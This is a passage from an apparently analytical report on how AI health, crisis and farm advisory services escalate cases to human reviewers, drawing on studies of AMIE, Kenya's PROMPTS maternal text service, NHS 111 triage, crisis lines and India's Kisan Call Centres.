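| Urgency | Please reply before 9 pm today, when she is due to take her next dose. |
| Decision needed | Should she keep taking valproate until she sees a specialist, and how soon should that be? |
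| Reason for escalation | Our rules send every question about stopping a prescribed medicine in pregnancy to a doctor. Stopping suddenly could cause seizures, but valproate can harm the baby. |
| What she reports | Age 26. Epilepsy since childhood. About nine weeks pregnant, counting from her last period. Takes valproate twice a day. No seizure today. |
| What I could not establish | The dose: the recording could be "two hundred" or "five hundred". The date of her last seizure. Whether she takes other medicines. She has had no scan, so the week of pregnancy is uncertain. |
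| What I have told her | Do not stop or change the dose before a doctor replies. Call the emergency number if you have a seizure. |
| If nobody accepts by 7 pm | The system will phone the doctor on call. |
| Attached | Recording, full conversation, SOAP note and draft reply. |

The doctor can tell from the reason for escalation what kind of check the case needs. Here a fixed rule requires escalation, so the doctor has to make a clinical decision. If the assistant had escalated because the recording was unclear, the doctor might only have needed to listen to it.

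The list of unknowns stops the doctor from mistaking a missing fact for a reassuring one. A note that left out her last seizure might suggest that she had not had one for years. The list is also more useful than a confidence score. Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE's confidence rose during the conversation but was unrelated to whether its diagnosis was right.

If the case includes what the assistant has already told the patient, the doctor is less likely to contradict it by accident. The service's doctors should approve in advance any instructions the assistant gives patients to follow while they wait, since telling someone to keep taking a medicine is also medical advice.

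The last step of I-PASS, in which the receiver repeats the main points, is the hardest to copy because in asynchronous review nobody is there to listen. For high-risk cases, the system could ask the doctor to type the decision in one line, such as "continue at the current dose, specialist within two days", and compare that line with the reply before sending the reply. In this case, the system should also ask the doctor to confirm the dose when it makes the comparison.

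### How review fails

A doctor's approval protects the patient only if the doctor finds the mistakes and corrects them without adding new ones. But in the g-AMIE trial, the reviewers' edits to the AI's notes improved the diagnosis in only four of 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Their edits to the human groups' notes improved the diagnosis in 10 to 12 of 60 cases, perhaps because those notes had more room for improvement.

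Under the rule for imperfect experts, a review is not worth a doctor's time if it makes the diagnosis worse more often than better. But the same reviewers consistently corrected invented or misremembered facts, and their edits improved the advice on follow-up. A service should find out which parts of a case its reviewers improve and have them focus on those parts.

**Approval without reading.** Neither AMIE study measured how often doctors approve a draft they have not read. The closest evidence comes from the Boston clinic, where doctors reported in 16 of 60 surveys that they had not had a chance to read AMIE's material before the appointment. Staff had to email each conversation by hand, and some doctors disliked preparing for the same patient twice. Those doctors could still notice a problem when they saw the patient, but a doctor who only approves a draft does not have that chance.

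The first remedy is to deliver the case inside the system the doctor already uses, at a time set aside for reviews. The system can also require the doctor to enter a detail specific to the case, such as the dose, before approving it. This takes a few seconds and is hard to do without reading the case. Limiting the number of reviews per shift helps too, since tired reviewers miss more.

Doctors who read an AI's draft may anchor on it, meaning they stick too closely to the first answer they see. The supervisors at the Boston clinic warned about this, and in 57% of surveys from doctors who had read AMIE's material, the doctors thought the material had probably or definitely changed what they did. That influence is useful if AMIE is right, but AMIE's first choice was not the final diagnosis in 43 of 98 cases. Anchoring cannot be the only problem, though, because the g-AMIE reviewers often changed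 a diagnosis for the worse.

One response is to show the facts first and reveal the AI's diagnosis only after the doctor has recorded an opinion. Penda Health's AI Consult works in a similar order, with the AI commenting on a clinician's own decisions. Withholding the diagnosis takes longer, so it suits cases where a wrong answer would do serious harm. In other cases, the note could list the facts that don't fit the first diagnosis. Neither AMIE study tested these changes.

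g-AMIE's notes were much longer than those of the human groups and took slightly longer to review. Reviewers often shortened them, for example by deleting the explanation of the diagnosis, and described the work as demanding. An AI can write a long note with almost no effort, but a doctor has to spend time reading it. If the extra length adds three minutes to each of 20 reviews, it takes up an hour of a doctor's day.

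Shortening notes too much is also risky. In one g-AMIE case, the note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then cited the absence of such pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. A sensible compromise is a one-screen summary with each statement linked to the patient's own words, so the doctor can check a suspicious detail without reading the whole conversation.

**Unclear responsibility.** Peeters and colleagues excluded 72 of the 2,585 eConsults they collected because the specialist never replied, and another 12 because the eConsult went to the wrong department. At that rate of non-response, a service that escalates 20 cases a day would get no reply to about one case every two days. Even when a specialist replies, it may be unclear who should do what. When the Dutch specialists advised a referral, the hospital saw the patient within six months in only 57% of cases.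 *Provision of Digital Primary Health Care Services* also reports complaints about unclear directions and a lack of follow-up by specialists.

Each case should therefore have one named owner at all times. Until a doctor accepts it, the owner should be a person at the service who watches the queue and can reassign the case, because software cannot take responsibility for a patient. After accepting it, the doctor should state who will carry out each step and by when. The case should stay open until someone confirms that the patient received and understood the reply, since it could go unread if a phone has no signal.

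### When the law requires a review

In many places, a licensed professional must take responsibility for individual diagnoses and treatment plans, however accurate the AI is. This is why g-AMIE withholds diagnoses and treatment plans. Similarly, the virtual clinic K Health issues no prescription without a doctor's approval. A service must have a professional review every such decision, so it can only save expert time by making each review shorter.

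The rules also determine who can do the review. Some American states let nurse practitioners work independently, while others require them to work with a doctor or under one. The patient's location can also matter. The Boston clinic cancelled one patient's telehealth appointment because she was outside Massachusetts at the time. An assistant should ask where the patient is before it puts a case in the queue, so the case doesn't wait for a doctor who isn't allowed to answer it.

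Individual advice is sometimes hard to recognize. For example, g-AMIE told one patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, which is arguably a recommendation. Three raters who labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations agreed on only 80% of them. Before launch, a service should have a lawyer and a clinician label a sample of its own conversations, and use the cases they disagree on to write a clearer rule.

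## Sort the queue and transfer callers on helplines

A telehealth doctor usually knows who the patient is and can follow up the next day, but a helpline may have only a voice or a line of text from someone who gives no name. The contact can end at any moment because a battery dies or the caller loses courage. If the caller is bleeding or has taken pills, a delay of even a few minutes can be dangerous.

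Hospital triage methods are hard to apply on a helpline because they assume that staff can see the patient. *KinyaMed* (2026) points out that the World Health Organization's 83-page manual for sorting sick children on arrival at hospital doesn't mention telephones or text messages. Staff using the manual look for signs of serious illness, such as a convulsion. A helpline has to ask about those signs and rely on what the caller notices.

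A helpline should therefore give its most important instruction first, in case the caller doesn't hear the rest. It should also ask early for a way to call back and, in a possible emergency, the caller's location.

### PROMPTS: from a text message to a nurse

Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Kenya, runs PROMPTS, a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. The service began by sending appointment reminders, but women wrote back with questions. It once received fewer than 100 questions a day and now receives 15,000, according to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026). *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers* (Williams, 2026) reports that PROMPTS had reached 4.4 million mothers in four African countries by November 2026.

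Women enrol at public clinics, so PROMPTS has a phone number for each of them and usually knows the stage of pregnancy. A question then goes through up to five steps:

1. **Sorting.** A language model gives the message an intent, meaning what it is about, and a priority. AI4D's *Revolutionizing Maternal Healthcare with AI* (2025) mentions more than 30 categories, from general concerns about pregnancy to specific questions about food.
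2. **Automatic answer.** If the question is routine, such as whether avocados are safe to eat, the software replies.
3. **Nurse.** An urgent message skips the automatic answers and enters a separate queue. A nurse can read the woman's earlier questions and phone her. Questions that the model cannot answer confidently also go to the nurses.
4. **Referral to a facility.** The nurse or the software tells the woman to go to a clinic or hospital.
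5. **Follow-up.** In some cases a nurse calls later to check that she received treatment.

The separate queue keeps a woman who is bleeding from waiting behind questions about avocados. ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, contrasts this queue with a first-in-first-out one in its description of the service.

In one Kenyan county, the referral can become a full handoff. Jacaranda Health's *Faith's Story* describes a woman nine weeks pregnant whose husband texted at 9 pm that there was a lot of blood. The software, which then handled urgent cases at night, replied within minutes that bleeding was a warning sign, advised going to hospital and asked whether she wanted an ambulance. When the couple said yes, it sent the details to an ambulance company, whose crew arrived 20 minutes later and phoned the hospital on the way. She lost the pregnancy, but she was in a hospital with skilled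 staff, and a helpdesk agent called the next morning to offer counselling. Nearly 900 women reached emergency help through this ambulance link that year.

The ambulance company accepted the case, a step missing from most chatbots' handoffs. The arrangement also needed no nurse at night, but it does need an ambulance, and Jacaranda Health notes that the county has few safe, affordable ones besides this company's.

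### How much time each nurse has

Published figures on the nurses' workload differ. Hamilton, in *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa*, an article for one of the service's funders, reports 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day, of which AI answers about 70%. The other 3,000 to 3,600 go to about a dozen nurses. That is 250 to 300 cases each, or less than two minutes per case in an eight-hour shift. If these nurses are the whole team and each works five days a week, only eight or nine are on duty each day, and they have little more than a minute per case.

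NPR's newer figures are 15,000 questions and 18 nurses, with about 7% of messages flagged as potentially urgent. The nurses' workload now depends on how many non-urgent questions they also answer. The table assumes that all 18 work an eight-hour shift every day and only answer questions.

| Share that goes to nurses | Cases a day | Cases per nurse | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (urgent messages only) | 1,050 | 58 | 8.2 |
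| 14% (share reported in an earlier trial) | 2,100 | 117 | 4.1 |
| 30% (Hamilton's figure) | 4,500 | 250 | 1.9 |

With a five-day week, the times fall to about 5.9, 2.9 and 1.4 minutes. The nurses also spend part of the shift auditing the automatic answers. A nurse may be able to approve a text about vitamins in two minutes, but she can't phone a frightened woman, ask about her bleeding and find out whether she has transport in that time. A service in this position gains a great deal from automating routine answers, because each extra percentage point that the AI can safely handle removes 150 cases a day, or about eight per nurse.

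Slow replies can also create more work. In 2024, Jacaranda Health noticed that a small group of mothers had each sent more than 100 questions in six months. Williams reports that many were repeats, sent because the first question was still waiting for a nurse. The organisation retrained the model to answer questions on more topics directly, and replies became faster. A simpler first step for any text helpline would be to merge repeated questions from the same number into one case and tell the user it is already in the queue. The software should still check each repeat for new symptoms.

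Software can also cause delays. In Ghana, PROMPTS' response time rose over one month from under two seconds to a peak of 45, although the ordinary monitors showed every part running. About 5% of the 27,000 mothers there had no pregnancy status on record, and the system kept trying to process those incomplete records. Jacaranda Health found the fault because it tracks how long a message takes to pass between the messaging system, the model and the helpdesk. It also tracks the share of incoming messages that the helpdesk resolves.

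### What the sorting can miss

Jacaranda Health's technology director told Hamilton that the model classifies a question's type and urgency with 90 to 93% accuracy. Accuracy is a poor measure of missed emergencies. If 7% of messages are urgent, a model that labelled every message routine would be right about urgency 93% of the time and miss every emergency. A buyer should instead ask for recall, the share of urgent messages the model identifies. A service with 1,000 emergencies a day would miss about 115 of them at the recall Jha and colleagues reported for the Indian assistant MATRI.

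Javaid Iqbal Sofi, an AI policy researcher, asked in an NPR report whether someone would notice if the system treated something urgent as routine, and how quickly. Jacaranda Health's nurses audit answers, and PROMPTS follows each reply with a message asking whether it answered the question. Both help to improve the service, but an audit a week later is too late for a woman who is haemorrhaging. Automatic answers about symptoms would be safer if they ended with the danger signs that should make the woman write again.

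Local phrases are one cause of missed emergencies. In Fast Forward's *Sathy Rajasekharan is Transforming Maternal Healthcare With AI* (2025), Jacaranda Health's co-director says that when a Kenyan mother writes "my baby is not playing", she means the baby has stopped moving in the womb. A model without local training tends to interpret this as a question about a newborn's development.

Combinations of symptoms also matter. PROMPTS has typically escalated on a single danger sign, such as heavy bleeding, and IDRC, a Canadian development funder, is paying for research on adding clinical and social risk factors. In *Scaling up health-care access for pregnant women and mothers using artificial intelligence*, IDRC presents as a success the case of a woman in her last trimester who reported headaches, swollen legs and abdominal cramps. PROMPTS advised her to drink more water, raise her legs and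 visit a health centre if she started bleeding. Her symptoms may well have been harmless, but headaches with swelling late in pregnancy can also be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. She would have needed a blood pressure check to rule it out.

### Does PROMPTS get women to hospital?

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial with 6,139 pregnant women at 40 health facilities, reported in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). Study staff invited women at half of the facilities to join PROMPTS. About 85% of the women at those facilities reported receiving its messages, compared with 9% at the others. The researchers interviewed the women by phone late in pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after the birth.

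Being offered PROMPTS slightly improved knowledge, preparation for birth, routine care, newborn care and the content of check-ups after birth, each by 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. The clearest practical gain was in the share of women who had the recommended number of check-ups after birth, which rose by about seven percentage points from 41%.

The result was weaker for the outcome that matters most for escalation, whether women sought care for danger signs. The difference on an index of this outcome was 0.04 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Care for the mother's own danger signs after birth rose by two percentage points from 14%, but there was no clear effect for danger signs in pregnancy or in newborns.

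The nurses' advice may still work, because the trial averaged over everyone offered the service, including the many women who never texted about an emergency. Even a very good handoff might barely change that average. The trial also took place in 2021 and 2022, before the current AI was introduced. Its results rely on women's own reports, and it was too small to detect effects on deaths or illness. *Jacaranda Health*, a page by another funder, the Mulago Foundation, likewise says the organisation needs stronger evidence on mortality.

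AI4D reports a much more impressive figure, that 90% of the high-risk cases PROMPTS flags receive timely hospital care, but it has no comparison group. In the trial, 54% of women at the facilities without PROMPTS said they had sought care for a danger sign in pregnancy, so some of the flagged women would have gone anyway. To measure the handoff, a service could follow up a random sample of flagged women and find out how many reached a facility, how long it took and what the staff found.

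### Telephone triage at NHS 111

England's NHS 111 phone line has much better data on sorting errors. It handles more than 50,000 calls a day in two stages. First, a call handler without medical training asks questions from a computer program and assigns an urgency level. The handler sends about a quarter of callers straight to emergency care and refers others to primary care or self-care. About half go to a second service, where a clinician, usually a nurse, typically calls them back and sorts them again.

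*Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) compared the two stages on 98,946 calls that went through both. The study linked each call to hospital records for the next 24 hours.

| Result | Call handler | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Callers rated as needing care within two hours | 71% | 20% |
| Of those, share who went to an emergency department | 21% | 46% |
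| Of callers later admitted to hospital, share rated as needing care within six hours | 94% | 82% |
| Of callers the emergency department found very urgent, share rated as needing care within one hour | 53% | 23% |

The call handlers over-triaged heavily. Without the second stage, about 50,000 more callers in this sample would have been rated as needing care within two hours. The clinicians removed most of this over-triage but also downgraded some seriously ill people. They gave a rating less urgent than "within six hours" to nearly one in five callers who were admitted to hospital within a day.

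Neither kind of error is easy to measure. People tend to go to an emergency department if a nurse tells them to, so attendance partly reflects the advice rather than the illness. This favours the clinicians, because they gave the final advice. A patient can also get worse after a correct decision. Of the admitted patients with low urgency ratings, 63% went home within a day, so many were probably not in great danger.

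The comparison suggests that a cautious first stage is practical for an AI helpline only if a second stage can quickly remove its false alarms. It also suggests that someone should check the downgrades. If a nurse changes an urgent flag to routine, the service could text the woman a few hours later to ask how she is, which costs almost nothing.

Sexton and colleagues also looked for patterns in the clinicians' possible under-triage. When they measured it by hospital admission, the odds were 71% higher between midnight and 6 am, and 66% higher for calls under five minutes than for calls of 10 to 15 minutes. The odds varied much more between individual clinicians. Even without the most extreme 5% of clinicians, the highest odds were about 16 times the lowest. Short calls may not cause mistakes, since clinicians probably spend less time on problems that sound simple. Still, the finding is a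 concern for a service whose nurses have two minutes per case.

Some callers never reach the first stage. *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* (Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson, 2026) reports that people abandon nearly 18% of NHS 111's 20.6 million yearly calls before anyone speaks to them. In Bradford, 5.8% of those who hung up went to an emergency department within three days with a problem that needed one, compared with 18% of those who got through. Those who hung up also arrived later, after a median of 10 hours instead of eight. Many of them were probably less ill, so the study can't show that waiting harmed them. But a larger share of them lived in the poorest areas, which is a good reason to text or call back anyone who gives up.

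Callers who get through don't always follow the advice. Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, examined 3.6 million calls and found that 11% of patients told to look after themselves or see a general doctor went to an emergency department anyway. Sexton and colleagues cite earlier findings that fewer than 70% of callers sent to emergency care went there, and that 88% of those who went after being told to care for themselves had urgent needs. A service should therefore count both the people who don't follow a referral and the people who were right to ignore advice to care for themselves.

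### Order a crisis queue by risk

Crisis lines have the same problem with less information, since many users are anonymous and some say little at first. Text services can sort users by the messages they write before a counsellor is free. Crisis Text Line, an American non-profit service, uses software to estimate suicide risk from the first messages and moves the people at highest risk to the front. Some of the words that predict danger are unexpected. It has reported that people who mentioned ibuprofen were much more likely to need emergency services than people who used the word "suicide", presumably because naming a drug suggests a plan.

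Suppose 20 people are waiting and a counsellor becomes free every four and a half minutes. The last person in line would wait 90 minutes. If that person has taken pills, moving them to the front cuts their wait to four and a half minutes and adds four and a half minutes for each of the other 19. The total waiting time stays the same. Sorting by risk helps only because a minute's wait matters more for some people than for others, and it can't make up for a shortage of counsellors.

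If new high-risk messages keep arriving, someone at the bottom of the list may never reach a counsellor. A maximum wait, after which a person moves up regardless of their score, would prevent this. As with danger signs, the software should check every new message, not only the first. I would be wary of telling users their position in a queue sorted by risk, since it may suggest to someone in distress that others deserve help more.

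### Transfer the person or give a number

Giving out a phone number is the easiest way to refer someone, but that person then has to decide to call, dial, wait and tell their story again. In a live transfer, the assistant or counsellor stays with the person, introduces the case and leaves only when someone has accepted it.

Suppose half of the users given a helpline's number call it, and 80% of those offered a transfer accept (both figures are invented). If the line answers nine out of ten calls in both cases, roughly as the American crisis line 988 does, 45 out of 100 people reach a counsellor with the number and 72 with the transfer. The assistant can also detect an unanswered transfer and try another line, but it may never detect that someone dialled a number and hung up.

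Live transfers are demanding for the service that receives them. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people a week. 988 received 7.4 million contacts in a year, or about 142,000 a week. Even if only a tenth of the 1.2 million live in the United States, transferring just those users to 988 would nearly double its load, and people who call it directly would wait longer.

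It would make sense to reserve live transfers for people who have a plan to harm themselves or have already done so, and for those who ask to be transferred. The AI can give others the number and offer to stay in the chat while they call. Any company that starts sending large numbers of people to a crisis line should agree the volume with the line first and help pay for the counsellors.

Follow-up is another way to close the gap. Gould and colleagues (2018) interviewed 550 people who had received follow-up calls from American crisis centres. About 80% said the calls had helped to stop them from killing themselves. There was no comparison group, and people who disliked the calls may have declined the interview, but the result is striking for a fairly cheap service. An anonymous chatbot can't follow up unless the user agrees to leave contact details.

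### What general chatbots do

General chatbots mostly refer users in crisis to helplines rather than handing them off. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT directs people who express suicidal intent to 988 in the United States and to other helplines elsewhere. In December 2025, Anthropic described a small model that scans conversations in its Claude app. If the model detects a risk of suicide or self-harm, the app shows a banner that points to helplines. Since January 2026, California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

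A chatbot can also alert someone the user knows. OpenAI introduced this for teenagers with linked parental accounts in September 2025. If the system detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case and can notify the parents by text or email. An adult could instead name a trusted contact in advance. Friends and relatives far outnumber counsellors, and they can visit in person. But they are not experts, and for some users, someone at home is causing the distress. The user should be able to change the contact at any time, and the alert should explain what to do without quoting the conversation.

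### Privacy, police and trust

Human review is supposed to prevent false alerts, but it means strangers read very private conversations, most of which are harmless. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations involve immediate danger, and a detector catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the other 99,900. Reviewers would read 1,089 conversations, and 999 of them would be false alarms. Skipping the review would be worse, because the false alarms would go straight to parents, friends or the police. The company can reduce the intrusion by showing reviewers only the relevant part of each conversation, and it should tell users beforehand that a reviewer may read what they write.

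Users also have reason to worry about what happens to their data later. In 2022, Politico revealed that Crisis Text Line had shared anonymised conversations with a company it had founded to sell customer service software. The organisation ended the arrangement within days. It had also used its data to sort its own queue, which many texters would probably accept. A service should keep crisis conversations out of advertising and product development, even with the names removed.

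Unwanted police visits are the most serious objection, since an encounter with armed officers can be frightening and sometimes deadly. American lines in the 988 network may send emergency services without consent as a last resort, while Trans Lifeline, a peer support line for transgender people, refuses to. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Who Are at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (Gould et al., 2016) covers 491 calls in which counsellors judged the danger to be immediate. The counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter of them.

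The counterargument is that some of those callers would have died without help. I think that is a good argument for letting a trained counsellor decide after speaking to the person, but a poor one for letting software decide, because at the detector's error rate above, eleven of every twelve visits would go to someone who was not in immediate danger.

Fear of such visits can also stop people from mentioning suicide at all. Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists, and the most common reason was fear of practical consequences, above all involuntary hospital treatment. If a chatbot alerts others too readily, its users may therefore disclose less and appear safer than they are. Promising complete secrecy would avoid this problem, but the service would then have to break the promise or do nothing when someone was dying.

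It is better to explain the limits in plain words before the user needs to know them, and to ask for agreement before each step. In Gould and colleagues' study, every caller was at immediate risk, yet counsellors worked with the caller on a plan to stay safe in about three quarters of the calls. An assistant can start in the same way by asking whether the person would like to talk to someone now, and whether it may pass on what they have already written.

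## Refer farmers to extension workers and specialists

Agricultural extension services advise farmers, bring them research results, and report their problems back to researchers. These services had a referral system long before chatbots, so designers of an AI farm adviser don't have to invent one. They need to find out which parts of the existing system work, because referring a farmer to an unstaffed desk wastes several days of the farmer's time and leaves the problem unsolved.

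### From the lead farmer to the laboratory

A typical referral chain has four steps, each offering more expertise but farther from the farm than the last. A lead farmer is an experienced neighbour who passes on advice. An extension worker covers many villages and can visit a field. A subject specialist, such as a plant pathologist at a university, knows one kind of problem well. A laboratory tests soil, leaves or insects when nobody can identify the cause by eye.

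*Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe et al., 2024) describes the first two steps in Kenya. Each lead farmer supports 15 to 30 others, and each extension agent is responsible for 1,000 to 5,000 farmers. At 25 farmers per lead farmer, an agent would need 40 to 200 lead farmers to reach everyone. Calling 200 lead farmers for ten minutes each would take about 33 hours, most of a working week.

One lead farmer told the researchers that he had formed a group because extension agents will address a group but are hard for one farmer to reach, and that they don't always pick up the phone. The agents said that farmers often ask about things outside the agents' expertise, which delays the answer. Since agents often have to pass questions on, an assistant could save a step by sending a suspected virus case straight to the pathologist. The agent should still get a copy, since the pathologist may need someone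 to go and look.

### India's Kisan Call Centres

The Indian government launched the Kisan Call Centres (*kisan* means farmer) in January 2004, with one free number for the whole country. Gandhi and Johnson (2017), in *Decision-Oriented Information Systems for Farmers*, describe the original three levels:

1. A phone adviser, usually an agriculture graduate, answers in the farmer's language.
2. If the adviser can't answer, an expert from a state university, research institute or government department joins by conference call.
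3. If the farmer still has no satisfactory answer, the adviser records the problem. Senior officials then reply by post or send an extension worker.

The second level is a live transfer and the third is asynchronous review, so the escalation system is complete as designed. An official flow chart in the study appears to be based on the first level resolving 98% of calls and passing on 2%.

The government redesigned the upper levels in 2011. mKisan's *Implementation of Escalation Process*, a later letter to the states, describes how unanswered questions go to an officer in the farmer's block (a subdivision of a district), then to the district and then to the state. Every block needs at least one officer from each department, and questions skip any block without a working internet connection. Senior officers can see the answers given by officers at lower levels and have mistakes corrected.

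The letter also lets farmers take a diseased plant to a village service centre, where the operator photographs it and enters the case. The operator may charge 3 rupees to record and escalate a question, and 2 more to deliver the expert's reply. An operator who answers without help earns the full 5 rupees at once, while one who escalates gets the last 2 only if an expert replies. If experts seldom reply, these fees give operators a reason to guess instead of escalating.

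### How many questions get stuck

The centres took more than 6.1 million live calls in the year to March 2017, or over 16,000 a day. Volume has since fallen. EximGuru reproduces figures given to India's parliament:

| Year | Calls received | Unanswered calls | Share unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 5.84 million | 364,000 | 6.2% |
| 2021–22 | 4.79 million | 206,000 | 4.3% |
| 2022–23 | 3.52 million | 169,000 | 4.8% |

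These figures measure only whether someone answered the call. Gandhi and Johnson also surveyed 458 users at five centres about the outcomes of their calls. These farmers said that 7.9% of their calls went unanswered, 8.8% dropped and 9.7% ended without a proper answer. About 75% got an effective answer. An older report in The Hindu gives a similar share for the Hyderabad centre, which had resolved about 1.5 million of its 2 million calls.

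If 9.7% of the 6.1 million calls ended without a proper answer, farmers had about 590,000 questions in a year that weren't properly answered. This national figure is rough because the survey covered frequent callers at five centres. At the flow chart's rate of 2%, only 122,000 calls would have gone to the experts. The second level's planners seem to have expected far fewer hard questions than farmers were asking, which would have been a problem even if that level had worked perfectly.

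Gandhi and Johnson surveyed 140 phone advisers, who reported that state experts were slow to take escalated calls and that officials at the third level often didn't respond, even by text message. They concluded that escalation was failing in most centres. Over 90% of the advisers often relied on their own knowledge, over 60% on internet searches and about half on colleagues. Business Standard's *How Kisan Call Centres work* describes three higher-level experts in Delhi who turned off their server between one and two every afternoon so that the phone wouldn't interrupt lunch. An escalation system should log every case that a specialist's desk doesn't accept, or nobody will notice a habit like this.

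The experts in this chain also had other jobs, and advisers' calls about farmers they didn't know were probably the easiest work to skip. Gandhi and Johnson recommend placing a unit of experts in each call centre to answer advisers' questions and maintain a shared database. An AI service could do something similar by paying agronomists for a few hours of work. It can still refer cases that need a visit to a block officer.

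According to SAMETI Assam, a state training institute for extension staff, a 2012 overhaul of the centres added a text message that summarises the advice in the farmer's language and a voicemail box with call-back. Both features are also worth copying. The written summary is especially useful for a dose, which a farmer can easily mishear or forget on the way to the shop.

The network has grown since the survey. The Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare's *Kisan Call Centres in Tamil Nadu* (2025) lists 17 locations and reports that the Tamil Nadu centre can exchange photographs and videos with farmers. IANS's *Dedicated Kisan Helpline Centre launched to support farmers of three NE states* (2026) reports that by June 2026 there were 22 centres, renamed Kisan Helpline Centres, which also handled grievances. Photographs should help the second level in particular, because an expert who is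 busy during the call can look at them later.

Indian farmers can also reach specialists through Kisan Sarathi, a platform that connects them with government scientists. According to PIB, the government's press office, the platform links services that include the call centres and village service centres. IANS's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026) reports 4,767 scientists, 29.5 million registered farmers and 1.92 million queries in about five years. That is roughly 80 queries per scientist per year, or three every two weeks. The scientists also have research to do, and a few may be much busier than average, but the platform could probably take more hard questions if an assistant prepared them well.

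### Plant clinics

A phone adviser can't pull up a plant and look at its roots. At a plant clinic, the farmer brings the plant to an adviser who can examine it. CABI, an international agricultural science non-profit, has helped governments set up several thousand of these clinics in more than 30 countries, mainly through its Plantwise programme, which began in 2011.

A clinic is often just a table at a market on a fixed day. The "plant doctor" is usually an extension worker with extra training in diagnosis. The farmer brings a sample, and the plant doctor examines it, asks about the field and writes down a recommendation. If the cause is unclear, the sample can go to a laboratory. CABI keeps a list of highly dangerous pesticides that plant doctors should not recommend.

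This arrangement saves expert time. An extension worker may need two days to visit ten farms, but ten farmers can bring samples to one table in a morning. However, the farmers have to travel and wait for clinic day, and the plant doctor can't see how a field drains or how the damage is spread across it.

An AI assistant could make each clinic visit more productive. It could tell the farmer when the next session is and to bring a whole plant with its roots, a healthy plant for comparison and a photograph of the field. It could also send the plant doctor a summary beforehand. A service that refers farmers to clinics should track how many farmers arrive, how many samples go on to a laboratory and how many results come back in time to save the crop.

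### Why farming cases are different

Many farm problems are hard to tell apart remotely. Yellow leaves can mean nitrogen deficiency, too much water, a root disease or a virus, which need very different treatments. Finding the cause often requires examining the soil or the underside of a leaf, so asking the farmer another question may not be enough. An escalation message should therefore state whether the case needs a photograph, a sample or a visit, since a photograph takes minutes, a sample takes days and a visit may take weeks.

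Each farming case in the queue needs a deadline. Unlike in a medical emergency, a few hours' delay rarely does harm, but even a perfect answer can be worthless a week late. Suppose the farmer with blight sees the first spots on Monday and has to spray by Friday. The phone adviser escalates the question that day, and on Tuesday the block officer replies that he doesn't know. According to The Hindu, the Hyderabad centre's third level promised to respond by phone or in writing within 72 hours. On that schedule, a phone call would reach the farmer by Friday, but a letter would arrive the following week.

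Demand also peaks for all farmers at the same time. Bangladesh's national farm call centre took 92,094 calls in the year to June 2026, with 4,926 in January and 10,141 in April (Shahriar, 2026, *Farmers' trust in 'Agriculture Call Centre' grows, calls top 92,000 annually*). If an expert service with the same pattern of demand had just enough staff for an average month and started April with no backlog, it would be about 4,700 cases, or 18 days of work, behind by the end of May. An 18-day wait in the main season is far too long for most pests. Such a service needs extra reviewers or a much lower escalation threshold during those months.

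A single wrong answer can also damage many farms. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, report from interviews that farmers often share an AI adviser's answers with their peers, and sharing advice is a lead farmer's job. Suppose a wrong answer on blight does as much harm as losing 20 expert reviews if one farmer follows it. If a lead farmer follows it and passes it to 20 others, half of whom also follow it, 11 farms suffer, including the lead farmer's. The harm then equals the loss of 220 reviews, and the escalation threshold rises from 95% to about 99.5%.

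A correct expert answer spreads in the same way, so reviewing a lead farmer's question can be worth 11 times as much as reviewing the same question from a single household. The assistant should ask users whether the advice is for their own field or for a group. If an expert later corrects an answer, the service should send the correction to everyone who received the original and ask lead farmers to pass it on.

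Some lead farmers told Singh and colleagues that they tried the chatbot's advice on their own farms before sharing it. This safeguard works well for a new seed variety, which they can watch for a season. It's much less useful against blight, which may destroy their neighbours' crops before the trial gives a result.

Some problems affect a farmer's neighbours from the start. A lead farmer in Meru County told the researchers that she had asked the chatbot about her cow's lumpy skin disease and saved the vet's fee. Lumpy skin disease is a contagious viral disease that many countries require vets to report. The answer may have been fine for her cow, but nobody who could warn other herders heard about the case. An assistant should escalate suspected reportable diseases even if there is no doubt about the treatment.

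Pesticides can endanger people who never spoke to the assistant, such as a hired worker with the sprayer, a child in the yard or whoever eats the vegetables. An agronomist can correct a dose but can't treat someone who has swallowed pesticide, so poisonings need a different referral. In Bengali, the two kinds of message are harder to tell apart because *bish* means both pesticide and poison. A farmer may ask which *bish* to use on yellow spots, so a rule that sent every message containing the word to the emergency services would overwhelm them with routine crop questions.

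### What current AI services do when they are unsure

Of the services below, only KrishokTech has a documented route to a person, and that route is a phone number.

| Service | When it is unsure | Route to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer.Chat | Gives no answer if its documents lack one | None described |
| Other services in the AIEP initiative | No shared rule for doubtful cases | None in the shared design |
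| PM-KISAN chatbot and Bharati AI | Published accounts do not say | None described |
| KrishokTech | Refers, asks, confirms or deletes a dose | The farmer can phone a call centre or emergency line |

The non-profit Digital Green runs **Farmer.Chat**, an assistant that searches approved documents and writes answers from them. In Kenya, 8,805 users asked it about 225,500 questions in roughly its first year. It answered close to 75% of them. Of the rest, 66% were about topics missing from its documents, 11% were about crops it didn't cover and 23% had nothing to do with farming.

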